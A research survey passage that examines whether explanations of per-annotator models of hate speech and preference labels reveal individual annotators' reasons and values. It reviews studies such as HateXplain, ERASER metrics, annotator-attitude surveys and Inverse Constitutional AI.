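Chen and colleagues check individual annotators more directly. A model imitates one annotator by generating a label and a reason, and a judge picks the annotator whose own answer is most similar. A correct pick is evidence that the model has learned something specific to that annotator, but this could be a habit of phrasing rather than the annotator's reason for the label.

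Researchers have to change the input to find out whether a model uses what its explanation highlights. Zhang and colleagues did this for QuMAB by masking the regions with the most attention. Performance fell by 0.16 to 0.17 more than when they masked random regions. This is better evidence than any of the BAE scores that the attention reflects what the model uses.

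## Comparing models with the annotators' own reasons

Researchers can ask real annotators for the reasons behind their labels, though they can't look up the rule as they can for simulated annotators. An annotator can mark the words that led to a label or write a sentence explaining it, and researchers call either one a rationale. If the explanation of annotator A's model highlights the words that A marked, it is more likely to reflect something about A. But almost everyone marks an obvious slur, so the explanation should also match A's rationale better than it matches other people's.

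### Matching each model to its own annotator

Suppose A and B both call the text "send those parasites back home" hateful. A marks "parasites", and B marks "send", "back" and "home". The two top-scoring words are "parasites" and "home" for A's model, and "back" and "home" for B's. Token F1 measures the overlap between a model's top words M and an annotator's marked words R:

F1 = 2|M ∩ R| / (|M| + |R|)

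It is 1 if the two sets are the same and 0 if they share no word.

| | A's marks | B's marks |
|---|---|---|
| A's model | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| B's model | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Two random words, on average | 0.27 | 0.48 |

The models average 0.73 with their own annotator and 0.20 with the other one, a difference of 0.53. The first average is not enough on its own because, as the last row of the table shows, random words match B much better than A when B has marked more words. This advantage is the same for both models, so the difference for random words is zero on average. A real comparison needs many texts, and several training runs per annotator to measure the noise floor.

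The result is most informative if the models learn only from labels. A's marks are then a separate source, so a match between them and the model's explanations suggests that the model has found something that matters to A. If a model also learned from A's marks, its explanations may match them only because it learned to reproduce them.

Researchers would most like to compare marked words when one annotator calls a text hateful and another calls it harmless, but the second annotator usually has nothing to mark. The comparison therefore works only on texts that both call hateful, unless the annotators explain their labels in sentences instead.

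### Plausible explanations that the model doesn't use

Plausibility is how well an explanation matches the reasons people give, and token F1 is one measure of it. Faithfulness is how well the explanation reflects what the model actually uses. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures of faithfulness that many researchers have since adopted:

comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the highlighted words)

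sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(highlighted words alone)

Here p is the probability of the label the model predicted for the whole text. Suppose A's model gives the example text a 0.90 probability of being hateful. Without "parasites" and "home", the probability falls to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.55. With only those two words, it is 0.80, so sufficiency is 0.10. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

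Suppose another explainer highlights only "parasites". This matches A's marks perfectly, so token F1 is 1. But if deleting the word lowers the probability only from 0.90 to 0.87, the model hardly relies on it. The explanation is then plausible but unfaithful. Token F1 doesn't measure faithfulness because it compares the highlighted words with a person's marks and doesn't use the model's predictions.

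Real explanations show the same split. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights with LIME for the same model. They measured plausibility by how highly each method ranked the words that people had marked. Attention scored 0.42 and LIME 0.28, while random scores would get 0.26. But LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, with 0.19 compared with 0.13 for attention, averaged over several numbers of deleted words.

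Training can also raise plausibility without raising faithfulness. In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) trained a recurrent network to put its attention on the words that people had marked in hateful and offensive posts. Token F1, which measures plausibility, rose from 0.37 to 0.51, while comprehensiveness, which measures faithfulness, stayed at 0.28. With BERT, the same training lowered the token F1 of the attention weights from 0.50 to 0.41, so it does not reliably improve plausibility either.

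Comprehensiveness can be misleading when researchers compare annotators, because it depends on which label each model predicts. The models of A and C for "those people go home" have identical word weights but different severity thresholds. Deleting "those" and "go" lowers A's probability of "hateful" from 0.73 to 0.33, a comprehensiveness of 0.40. C's model predicts "harmless" with a probability of 0.55, and the same deletion raises this to 0.87, a comprehensiveness of −0.32, even though the explanation is equally accurate for both models. Measuring the drop in the log-odds of "hateful" avoids this problem, because the drop is 1.7 for both.

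### Marked words on hateful posts

HateXplain was the first hate speech dataset with marked words. It has 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, with an average length of 23 words, and workers marked about 5.5 words per hateful or offensive post. The dataset is poorly suited to comparing an annotator's model with that annotator's own reasons. Mathew and colleagues asked for marks only after a majority had called a post hateful or offensive, and they asked workers to justify the majority label. They tried to return each post to the people who had labelled it but could not always do so. Some marks may therefore come from people who disagreed with the label or had never labelled the post.

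Some of the labels are also in doubt. For *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 test posts where a model's label differed from the dataset's. They considered 335 of the dataset's labels problematic, including "normal" labels on posts with derogatory language about a group. Another reviewer might see some of these as differences of opinion, but if a label is a mistake, the marks justifying it are not anyone's real reasons.

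In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how much such marks vary and whether models can learn the variation. They used HateXplain and HateBRXplain, for which two experts labelled 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians as offensive or not. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for marked words on HateXplain, and 0.75 and 0.62 on HateBRXplain. The higher alpha for marked words on HateXplain does not necessarily mean that the workers agreed more about reasons than about labels, since they marked words for a label that the majority had already settled.

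Muscato and colleagues trained models on hard and soft versions of the labels and marks. The hard version keeps the majority label and the words that at least half of the annotators marked. The soft version keeps proportions, so a word that one of three people marked gets 0.33. In one of their two training methods, the loss combines errors on the labels with errors in the attention weights:

L = L_label + 10 × L_rationale

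The table shows results for the soft version of this method that had the best plausibility. Label mismatch is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predicted and actual label proportions, where lower is better.

| | Accuracy | Label mismatch | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain, hard | 0.696 | 0.180 | 0.651 | 0.417 |
| HateXplain, soft | 0.684 | 0.120 | 0.681 | 0.406 |
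| HateBRXplain, hard | 0.904 | 0.061 | 0.745 | 0.454 |
| HateBRXplain, soft | 0.909 | 0.048 | 0.655 | 0.388 |

Muscato and colleagues conclude that their measures generally favour softer training. This holds here for the proportions of labels, as one would expect of models trained on proportions, but the evidence for explanations is mixed. Soft training raised token F1 by 0.03 on HateXplain and lowered it by 0.09 on the Brazilian comments. They used one fixed random seed, so it is unclear which of these differences would appear again in a second run. The overlap between the words that a hard and a soft model highlighted, which was 0.42 on HateXplain, is difficult to interpret for the same reason, since two runs of the hard model might differ nearly as much.

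The soft models learn how marks are spread across annotators, not who marked what. In one post attacking supporters of immigration, three workers marked six, eight and five words. Two of them called the post hateful and one called it offensive. The soft model highlighted all nine words that at least one worker had marked, although no worker had marked all nine. Its token F1 with the three workers averages 0.82. The hard model highlighted exactly the six words that one worker had marked, and averages 0.87. The soft model also reversed the label split, giving "offensive" a probability of 0.7 and "hateful" 0.3. One example proves little, but it shows that an explanation can include every worker's reasons without matching any one worker's.

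### The same label for different reasons

In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) collected reasons in a way much better suited to comparing people. They recruited 744 annotators in six groups, combining two age ranges with three ethnicities (Black, Latino and White). Each annotator labelled about ten texts and marked the words that supported their own label rather than someone else's, because people often explain other people's choices wrongly. The texts came from two sentiment datasets and one dataset of common-sense questions.

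The comparison covered only marks on texts where all six groups had chosen the same label, such as 209 of the 480 texts in one sentiment dataset, so differences in the marks can't come from differences in labels. On the sentiment texts, young Black annotators' marks overlapped least with the other groups', while White annotators' marks were, on average, closer to everyone else's.

Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues then trained 16 models on existing sentiment and common-sense labels and extracted the words each model relied on. The models were not trained on the words the annotators had marked as their reasons, so any match could not come from copying them. On sentiment, the models' explanations usually matched the reasons of older annotators better than those of younger annotators of the same ethnicity. A model that predicted a group's labels well did not necessarily match the group's reasons,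 so accuracy alone does not show whether the reasons match.

Across the 16 models, token F1 averaged 0.29, and the gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups averaged a modest 0.054. Each text had only one annotator from each group, so any effect of age or ethnicity is mixed with individual habits, such as marking whole phrases. Reassigning people at random between groups would show how large a gap chance alone produces. With about ten texts per person, there is also too little data to model any individual.

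### Predicting an annotator's label and reason

Written reasons are available for fewer annotators but in larger numbers. Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026), in *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, used the natural language inference data from *VariErr NLI*, in the version that Leonardelli and colleagues released for their competition. It has 488 items and four annotators, who could give an item more than one label. The classifier joins the text's vector to an annotator embedding and to a vector of traits such as age and nationality. A language model then writes the annotator's reason, in one of two designs:

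- **The post-hoc explainer** receives a written prompt with the two sentences, a description of the annotator and the classifier's probabilities for the three labels.
- **The prefixed bridge explainer** also receives the classifier's internal vector, which a small network converts into a form that the language model can read.

The table gives scores out of 100 on the 50 test items. Similarity measures how close the generated reason is in meaning to the annotator's own.

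| | F1, post-hoc | F1, bridge | Similarity, post-hoc | Similarity, bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 87.9 | 94.3 | 49.9 | 55.2 |
| Annotator 2 | 96.7 | 92.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 |
| Annotator 3 | 90.4 | 92.0 | 50.0 | 53.5 |
| Annotator 4 | 92.4 | 95.5 | 48.7 | 45.8 |
| All | 92.3 | 93.9 | 51.0 | 53.4 |

An earlier classifier by the same group, without explanations, had an F1 of 70.5. Sarumi and colleagues credit the rise to modelling explanations, but their design makes this hard to believe. Training the post-hoc explainer has no way to change the classifier, and the classifier is frozen while the bridge explainer trains. Learning to write reasons therefore can't have improved the classifier's predictions.

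The annotators' true labels may have been included in the test prompts. In training, the post-hoc explainer's prompt contains the labels that the annotator gave. Sarumi and colleagues add the classifier's probabilities to the prompt at test time but do not mention removing the true labels. If the labels stayed in and the F1 scores depend on the explainer's output, the scores partly measure copying. In one published example, the classifier's most likely label was neutral, at 0.55, yet the explainer generated a reason for calling the pair a contradiction. It also repeated the probabilities, so it does copy parts of its prompt.

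Scores above 92 look surprising given other results on the same data. Chen and colleagues trained separate adapters that predicted an annotator's label correctly 51 or 64 percent of the time, depending on the language model, although their study used a different split and measure. The annotators also rejected many of their own labels on review. Until someone repeats the test with the true labels removed, the rise from 70.5 is not evidence that explanations help to predict labels.

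The per-annotator scores are also weak evidence of differences between people. Annotator 2 has the highest F1 with one explainer and the second lowest with the other, and each annotator has only about 50 test labels. The similarity scores compare each generated reason only with the target annotator's reason. Since all four annotators wrote about the same two sentences, a generated reason could be just as similar to the other three annotators' reasons.

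### Recognising an annotator from many reasons

Chen and colleagues tested whether the four annotators' reasons are distinctive. They turned each label and reason into a vector, trained a classifier to guess which annotator wrote them, and tested it on items it hadn't seen. Random guessing would be right about 25 percent of the time. When the vector also included the item's sentences, the classifier was right 41.9 percent of the time, because the vector mostly reflected the subject of the sentences.

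To reduce this effect, they removed the part of the vector that pointed in the same direction as the item. If e is the vector for the label and reason, x is the vector for the item, and both have length 1, what remains is

r = e − (e · x)x

Accuracy rose to 56.5 percent. Averaging the vectors of many annotations by the same person raised it much further, from about 57 percent for one annotation to 96.4 percent for 50. Averaging helps because an annotator's habits recur from item to item while the subject changes. If the effects of the subject are unrelated across items, averaging 50 vectors shrinks those effects by a factor of √50, or about seven, and leaves the effects of the habits intact.

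A permutation test supports this result. Chen and colleagues shuffled the annotators' names among the reasons for each item 5,000 times and measured how much of the variation in 20 features, such as length and use of negation, the names accounted for. The real names accounted for 3.9 percent on average, compared with 0.6 percent for shuffled names (p = 0.0002). Annotators therefore have individual habits, but these are faint in any one reason. Researchers could use the same shuffle to test whether models match their own annotators' marks better than other people's.

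Models that imitate the annotators show the same contrast between single reasons and groups of reasons. For the better of the two language models trained with separate adapters, the judge matched a single generated answer to the intended annotator 30.0 percent of the time. Training each model further to prefer its own annotator's answer to another person's raised this to 32.8 percent. But a classifier given groups of 20 generated answers assigned the intended annotator an average probability of 0.87.

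The annotators may be recognisable mostly by their writing style rather than by how they reason. One wrote the longest reasons, and another used the most first-person words and hedging words such as "might". After Chen and colleagues removed everything that a linear model could predict from such surface features, a classifier still recognised the human annotators from groups of reasons 98 percent of the time. However, the features do not cover every habit of phrasing, and Chen and colleagues describe the signal as a mixture of interpretation and writing style.

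### Reasons that people construct afterwards

Annotators may not know why they chose a label. Someone might react to the sneering tone of a post but, when asked which words explain the label, mark a slur because it is the easiest reason to defend. A model that highlights the slur has then matched what the annotator considers a good justification, which may not be what prompted the label.

The wording of the question probably affects how often this happens. The HateXplain workers marked words that could justify a label, which invites them to defend it. For the common-sense questions, Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues asked people to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident in their answer. This is close to comprehensiveness, but for a person instead of a model. It still relies on people's predictions about themselves, but researchers can test those predictions. If A marks "parasites",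 they can show A "send those people back home" some weeks later and see whether the label changes.

Reasons that A constructs after labelling can still be informative about A if they are consistent over many texts. The results of Chen and colleagues support this, since reasons invented at random would not identify their author. But consistency shows only that the reasons are characteristic of A, and they may not have led to A's labels. An annotator could blame the slur every time, whatever led to the label, and someone who always writes long sentences is consistent too.

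A model trained on A's labels alone provides better evidence. If A's marks had nothing to do with A's labels, the model should match A's marks no better than B's. A better match over many texts and seeds therefore links A's stated reasons to A's judgements. This evidence isn't quite conclusive, because slurs and a sneering tone often occur together, and the model could learn to use the slurs even if A was reacting to the tone.

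### From inference to hate speech

The strongest evidence that individual reasons are recognisable comes from four people judging pairs of sentences. Their habits included how strictly they checked evidence and how they handled missing information. Someone judging hate speech may think about who could be hurt, who is speaking or whether a remark is a joke. These reasons might vary more between people than reasons about inference do, but no result here shows that.

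From a single label and reason, Chen and colleagues' classifier identified the annotator 56.5 percent of the time for inference and 87.5 percent for paraphrases, where people rated how closely two questions matched on a scale from −5 to 5. Part of the gap probably comes from the ratings, which the vectors included. One annotator gave low scores 59 percent of the time, and another gave high scores 79 percent of the time. In hate speech labelling, too, the labels alone are enough to recognise someone with a low severity threshold. Researchers should therefore leave the label out of the vector and compare only reasons for the same label.

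The methods carry over more easily than the numerical results, but they need data in which the same people label many shared texts and give a reason for each of their own labels. HateXplain has enough labels, since at most 253 workers labelled its posts, an average of about 240 each, but it lacks a reliable link between the person who chose a label and the person who marked the words. Muscato and colleagues passed over another hate speech dataset, Gaze4Hate, partly because so many more people annotated it, but having many people judge the same texts would be an advantage for matching models to their own annotators.

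## From differences in words to differences in values

Suppose the word "home" has more weight in every model of annotator A than in any model of annotator B, the difference persists under resampling, and A also marks the word as a reason for the label. The difference is then unlikely to be due to chance, and A and B probably judge texts with "home" differently. But they could do so for several reasons, not all of which concern their values.

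### Five causes of a stable difference

| Cause | Trace in the models | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Severity threshold | A different bias, with similar word scores | A and B put texts in the same order from mildest to worst |
| Reading of dialect or irony | Different scores for dialect words, or for ordinary words in ironic texts | A and B paraphrase the text differently |
| Knowledge of a coded term | A high score for the term in one model and about zero in the other | B changes the label after learning what the term means |
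| Understanding of the instructions | A whole class of words, such as swearwords, counts for only one annotator | The difference shrinks when both get the same detailed definition |
| Weighing of values | Any of the above | The difference remains after the other checks, and a separate measure of values predicts it |

An annotator's values produce no distinctive pattern in a per-annotator model's explanations. For example, someone who puts free speech first may flag only the worst texts, which looks like a high threshold, while someone who worries about the safety of one group may react strongly to its name, which looks like knowledge of a coded term. Researchers therefore need evidence from outside the model to rule out the other causes.

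To test whether annotators A and B differ in their thresholds, researchers can show them pairs of texts and ask which text in each pair is worse. Answering doesn't require a threshold, so if A and B give the same answers but different labels, they differ only in where they set the threshold. They may still set it differently because of their values.

Irony is hard to detect from average word scores because the same words support opposite labels in sincere and ironic texts. Asking annotators to paraphrase a text before they label it is a more direct way to detect it. Local knowledge similarly affects labels. Xu and Jurgens cite work in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators.

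In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), Davani, Díaz and colleagues provide the best evidence on how instructions affect disagreement. They asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate social media comments, and gave a random half a definition of "extremely offensive" language. The F statistic for differences between eight world regions was 18.95 without the definition and 15.22 with it, where a value near 1 would mean no difference. If the two halves were otherwise alike, the definition removed about a fifth of the regional variation. A fuller definition might remove more, since this one described only the top of the rating scale.

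If giving annotators a definition makes B's labels match A's, B may only be following the new rule, so researchers should ask annotators what they took the original question to mean before giving them the definition.

### The argument premise by premise

The argument from explanations to values needs six premises:

1. A's model predicts A's labels because it has learned A's tendencies, and the same holds for B.
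2. The explanations reflect what the models use.
3. The difference between the explanations is larger than retraining or careless labelling would produce.
4. The words that each model uses are the words its annotator responds to.
5. A and B understand the texts and the task in the same way.
6. People who respond to different words hold different values, and people who respond to the same words share them.

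Researchers can test the first three premises with held-out labels, word deletion and permutation tests. Dissenters are the hardest case, because models predict their labels least accurately, as Lowmanstone and colleagues found. To test the fourth premise, researchers need A's labels for texts that contain "home" without the words that usually accompany it.

The last two premises cause more trouble, as a simple model of a judgement shows. Let v be how much an annotator cares about a certain harm, r how strongly the annotator believes that a text does this harm, and t the threshold. The annotator's score for the text is

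s = v × r − t

The labels depend on the product of v and r, so they don't determine either number separately. The verb "gypped", meaning cheated, probably comes from "Gypsy", a name that many Roma people consider a slur. In this invented example, A knows the history, B does not, and C knows it but hardly minds.

| | Concern about harm to Roma people, v | Belief that the word does harm, r | Word's contribution | Contribution after learning the history |
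|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| B | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| C | 0.125 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A and B rely on different words even though they have the same values. The word "gypped" contributes equally little to the judgements of B and C, whose values differ. Collecting more labels for texts with this word, or doing more training runs, would not separate B from C. Telling both of them the word's history would, because only B's judgement would change. But B might change a label just to please the researcher, so it is better to mix new texts containing "gypped" into a later batch than to ask about the same text again.

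In the opposite case, two people rely on the same word for opposed reasons. Suppose D and E both flag posts that contain a reclaimed slur, one that members of the targeted group now use among themselves. D objects because the word has long demeaned Black people, while E looks down on the way Black people speak. If the word adds 1.5 to the score for both, their explanations match, and a researcher would conclude that they share a standard. A politely worded post against Black people would reveal the difference, because D would flag it and E would not.

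A difference in words can therefore occur without a difference in values, and vice versa. To find out which values people hold, researchers need to ask them about more than the texts.

### Surveys of annotators' attitudes

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) did this with 641 Americans. Each person rated the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, then filled in questionnaires on seven attitudes. Five posts were hostile to Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swearwords but attacked nobody, such as a complaint about mosquito bites. The table shows how strongly an attitude correlated, across people, with the average rating of a set of posts. A dash means the researchers found no significant association.

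| | Anti-Black posts, rated racist | Posts with swearwords, rated offensive | African American English, rated racist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | – | 0.09 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | – | – |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.47 | – | – |
| Altruism | 0.44 | – | – |
| Empathy | 0.29 | – | – |
| Traditionalism | −0.24 | 0.25 | – |
| Belief in "correct" English | −0.17 | 0.11 | – |
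| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.17 | 0.08 (just short of significance) |

The largest correlation, −0.57, means that racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in people's average ratings of the five anti-Black posts (0.57² ≈ 0.32). Ratings of a single post would be noisier, so the correlation would be smaller.

Conservatives rated anti-Black posts lower than liberals did and posts with swearwords higher. The same reversal appears for traditionalism. A general difference in severity threshold can't explain this pattern, because it would move both ratings in the same direction. These results are good evidence that people disagree about which kinds of content are objectionable, and not only about how bad content must be to count as objectionable.

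The correlations are weaker evidence about values, because some of the scales measure beliefs about facts. Two people may both want to prevent harm but disagree about whether hate speech causes it. The scale for racist beliefs includes the denial that racial inequality exists, and one of the posts claimed that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". Someone who agrees with a post is unlikely to call it racist, so part of the correlation comes from asking nearly the same question twice. People also answered the questionnaires after rating the posts, and may have tried to make their answers consistent with their ratings.

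Sap and colleagues then had 173 people rate 571 posts, with six ratings per post and one question per attitude. This is closer to how researchers build a dataset. Fewer associations were significant, but people with racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings for racism. People who supported free offensive speech gave posts in African American English higher ratings for racism. A commitment to free speech doesn't easily explain this, so the question about it may partly have measured political identity. Conservatives also gave higher racism ratings to posts containing a reclaimed slur, so the example of D and E is realistic.

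### Moral concerns in 21 countries

Davani and colleagues measured something closer to values. Their participants each rated 40 comments on a scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", then answered 36 questions about six moral concerns. Two of these concerns, Care (avoiding physical and emotional harm) and Purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual degradation), helped explain the differences between regions.

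The researchers split each person's Care score into a country average and a personal deviation:

Care of person i = average Care in i's country + i's deviation from that average

Annotators who scored one point above their country's average on Care gave ratings that were 0.14 points higher on average, and for Purity the difference was 0.05. Both differences were highly significant but small on a five-point scale. The coefficient for a country's average Care was larger, at 0.27, but too uncertain to be significant (p = 0.087), as one would expect with only 21 countries.

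Individual differences accounted for 39.5 percent of the variance in ratings, compared with 2.9 percent for countries and 0.7 percent for regions. Davani and colleagues conclude that moral values play a crucial role, but Care can explain only a small part of those individual differences. If personal deviations in Care have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, they would shift ratings by about 0.1 points, while the differences between individuals have a standard deviation of about 0.8. Care would then explain between 1 and 2 percent of the variance between individuals.

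The individual differences in this analysis are also differences in how high a person's ratings are overall, so in a per-annotator model they would mostly end up in the bias term. The effect of Care would appear there too, because people higher in Care rated comments in general as slightly more offensive. A researcher who ignores the bias term and compares only word scores would therefore miss this study's finding about Care.

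Neither survey included explanations of per-annotator models. To connect the two kinds of evidence, researchers could compute a word's score in each annotator's model and correlate it with the annotators' answers about Care. They would need about 85 annotators for an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 at the usual significance threshold, and nearly 800 for a correlation of 0.1. Each annotator would also have to label enough texts to train a reliable model.

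### Reading a group average into a person

Annotators' attitudes are rarely recorded, so researchers may use demographic groups instead, as in the comparison of immigrants and students on the Brexit tweets. Assuming that a group's average holds for its individual members is called the ecological fallacy. For example, if women flag 30 percent of posts on average and men 25 percent, and individual rates in both groups have a standard deviation of 15 points, a randomly chosen man will flag more posts than a randomly chosen woman about 41 percent of the time.

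Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether annotators' demographic groups help to predict their individual labels. They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans, about 22 per person. They started with a multi-task model that had a separate head for each annotator. A second version added a layer for each group between the encoder and the heads, so that all women, for instance, shared one layer. A third version kept these layers but shuffled people between the groups. This control separates the effect of the demographic information from that of a larger model.

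The real groups never did significantly better than the shuffled ones for gender, age, education or sexual orientation. For women, the F1 score was 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with shuffled groups. However, every version had learned from each person's own labels, which may have made the group information redundant. The result therefore does not show that demographics are useless for predicting the labels of someone whose labels are unknown.

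Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics*. They fine-tuned the language model Llama 3 8B to predict individual ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment, with 2,614 annotators in total and 30 random seeds per setting. For new texts rated by annotators seen in training, adding age, gender, race and education to the input improved the predictions. Adding an annotator ID improved them much more, and adding both was no better than adding the ID alone. For new annotators, demographics gave almost no advantage over the text alone.

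The researchers found the reason by separating annotators with a unique combination of traits from those who shared theirs with many others. The large gains were for the unique profiles. A description such as "Hispanic, 40 to 44 years old, a woman, a college degree" can identify an individual if only one annotator fits it. The model then learns that person's habits rather than a tendency of the group.

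Explanations of such a model can mislead. If replacing "a woman" with "a man" in the input changes the prediction, a researcher might conclude that women object to the text, when the model has only stopped recognising one annotator. Testing the model on new annotators is a simple way to detect this.

These results don't rule out group differences on particular subjects. The 2023 study used a broad notion of toxicity, and Orlikowski and colleagues expect demographics to help more when the texts are about the groups in question. They cite evidence that LGBTQ annotators tend to rate homophobic content as more toxic than others do. Both studies also used only annotators in the United States.

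### Disagreement about which value is involved

Even when the explanation of A's model is trustworthy, somebody has to decide which value it reflects. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, studied how people decide which values an argument reflects. One argument for a multi-party political system was that it would bring new ideas forward. One annotator linked this to universalism, a concern for everyone's welfare, and another linked it to achievement and personal security. Two researchers reading the same list of words from an explanation could just as easily link it to different values.

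The study used four annotators and eight values, and counted an argument as disputed for a value if the annotators didn't all agree. One approach was to train models to predict each annotator's choices and look for differences between the predictions. Another was to train a model to predict disagreement directly. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the values, with BERT as the encoder.

| Method | F1 for finding disputed arguments |
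|---|---|
| Separate model for each annotator | 0.36 |
| Shared encoder with a head for each annotator | 0.25 |
| One model that receives the annotator's ID | 0.32 |
| Direct prediction of disagreement | 0.70 |
| Random guessing | 0.51 |

Homayounirad and colleagues note that the per-annotator models mostly did worse than random guessing, but the comparison is probably unfair to the models. Random guessing has a precision equal to the share of disputed cases in the test data. This was between 0.51 and 0.55 for every value, although some values caused much more disagreement than others, so the guesses were apparently scored on data with equal numbers of disputed and undisputed cases. The researchers had balanced the data for direct prediction by adding paraphrases, which they could not do for the per-annotator models. If only a quarter of the cases were disputed, guessing would score 0.33,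 close to the per-annotator models' scores.

Those models still did poorly, partly because errors add up. If four models are each right 80 percent of the time and make independent errors, they will disagree with one another on about 59 percent of the arguments on which all four people agree. So even fairly accurate models of individuals can misrepresent how those individuals differ.

### Principles and concepts instead of words

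An explanation in terms of concepts, such as "objects to insults against Roma people", could cover many different words and would come closer to describing a value. Researchers have developed such explanations mainly for the preference judgements used to train chat assistants. A person picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and developers train the assistant to produce the kind of responses people pick.

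Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, compress such choices into a short list of written principles, called a constitution. A language model proposes principles that might explain each choice, and the program merges similar ones. It then tests how well each principle predicts the choices and keeps the best. The aim is to find the constitution c with at most n principles that maximises

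agreement(original choices, choices a language model makes when following c)

The method can recover principles that the language model would not apply by itself. When the researchers reversed the choices in a standard dataset, GPT-4o agreed with 27 percent of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66 percent with one it had written from other pairs.

Findeis and colleagues' results are much less secure for individuals. The team wrote constitutions for two users, one from 9 choices and the other from 12, and tested each constitution on the same choices it was written from. A principle whose votes were random would match at least 8 of 9 choices about 2 percent of the time, so about two of 100 unrelated candidates would match that well by luck.

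The results for groups have a different problem. People born in one region were unusually fond of responses from Mistral-7b, a language model, and their constitution suggested that they valued conciseness. But the researchers used only pairs where these people chose Mistral-7b. Any consistent feature of that model's responses would predict all of those choices, even if people made them for another reason. To show that conciseness mattered, the researchers would need pairs where the same people rejected Mistral-7b or chose between two other models.

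A principle can also be a surface feature phrased as a rule. "Select the response that provides a numbered list format" predicted 73 percent of the relevant choices in one dataset, but few people would call it a value. Findeis and colleagues stress that several constitutions may fit equally well and that none can prove what an annotator's reasons were, and their software displays a warning to that effect.

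Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, find the concepts before looking at the choices. They turn each response in a pair into a vector and subtract one vector from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds its input from a few active features, then describes each difference with about 4 of 32 features. A language model names each feature after reading five examples, and a regression estimates how the feature affects a response's chance of being chosen, with length held constant.

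A dataset can't show how annotators weigh a feature that never varies in what they judge. If both responses to every prompt are equally polite, the choices contain no information about how much annotators value politeness. Similarly, a model of A's hate speech labels can't show how A weighs sarcasm if A never labelled a sarcastic text.

The features predicted choices reasonably well. Their average AUC (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) was 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a model that is hard to interpret. In one dataset, a language model judged that at least one active feature matched the person's written reason in 60 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent for randomly chosen inactive features.

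But the names of the features can be wrong or incomplete. Movva and colleagues keep a name if it correlates significantly with the feature on 300 examples. After correction for 32 tests, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, which accounts for only 3 percent of the feature's variation. They therefore recommend reading examples before relying on a name.

Correctly naming a concept that affects annotators' choices does not explain why it affects them. In one dataset, emphasising sustainability and eco-friendly options lowered a response's chance of being chosen by 34 percentage points. The annotators may have disliked environmentalism, or they may have wanted cheaper suggestions or an answer that kept to the question. The same problem arose with D and E, but there it involved a word rather than a concept.

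Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, address it by letting people correct the conclusions. They point out that a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State has also chosen the name that comes first in the alphabet, and that a standard preference model has no reason to ignore this. Their method has a language model list reasons for choosing either option and condense them into a few dimensions, such as public versus private in moral dilemmas. After each choice, participants see what the model would infer about them and can remove or change it. Training then looks for preference weights θ that minimise

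prediction error on the choices + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The middle term keeps the weights small. The last term pulls them towards θ̄, the weights implied by the participant's corrections, and μ sets how strongly.

In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, restricting the model to these dimensions improved its predictions of new choices, and participants' edits improved them further. Better predictions are stronger evidence than a participant's approval alone, because a flattering but false description should not help predict what the person does next. This method comes closest of those here to identifying values, since people can reject a motive that merely fits their choices. However, they can edit only the dimensions they are given. Wojtowicz and colleagues used ten for moral dilemmas, and a participant who cares about something else cannot add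 it.
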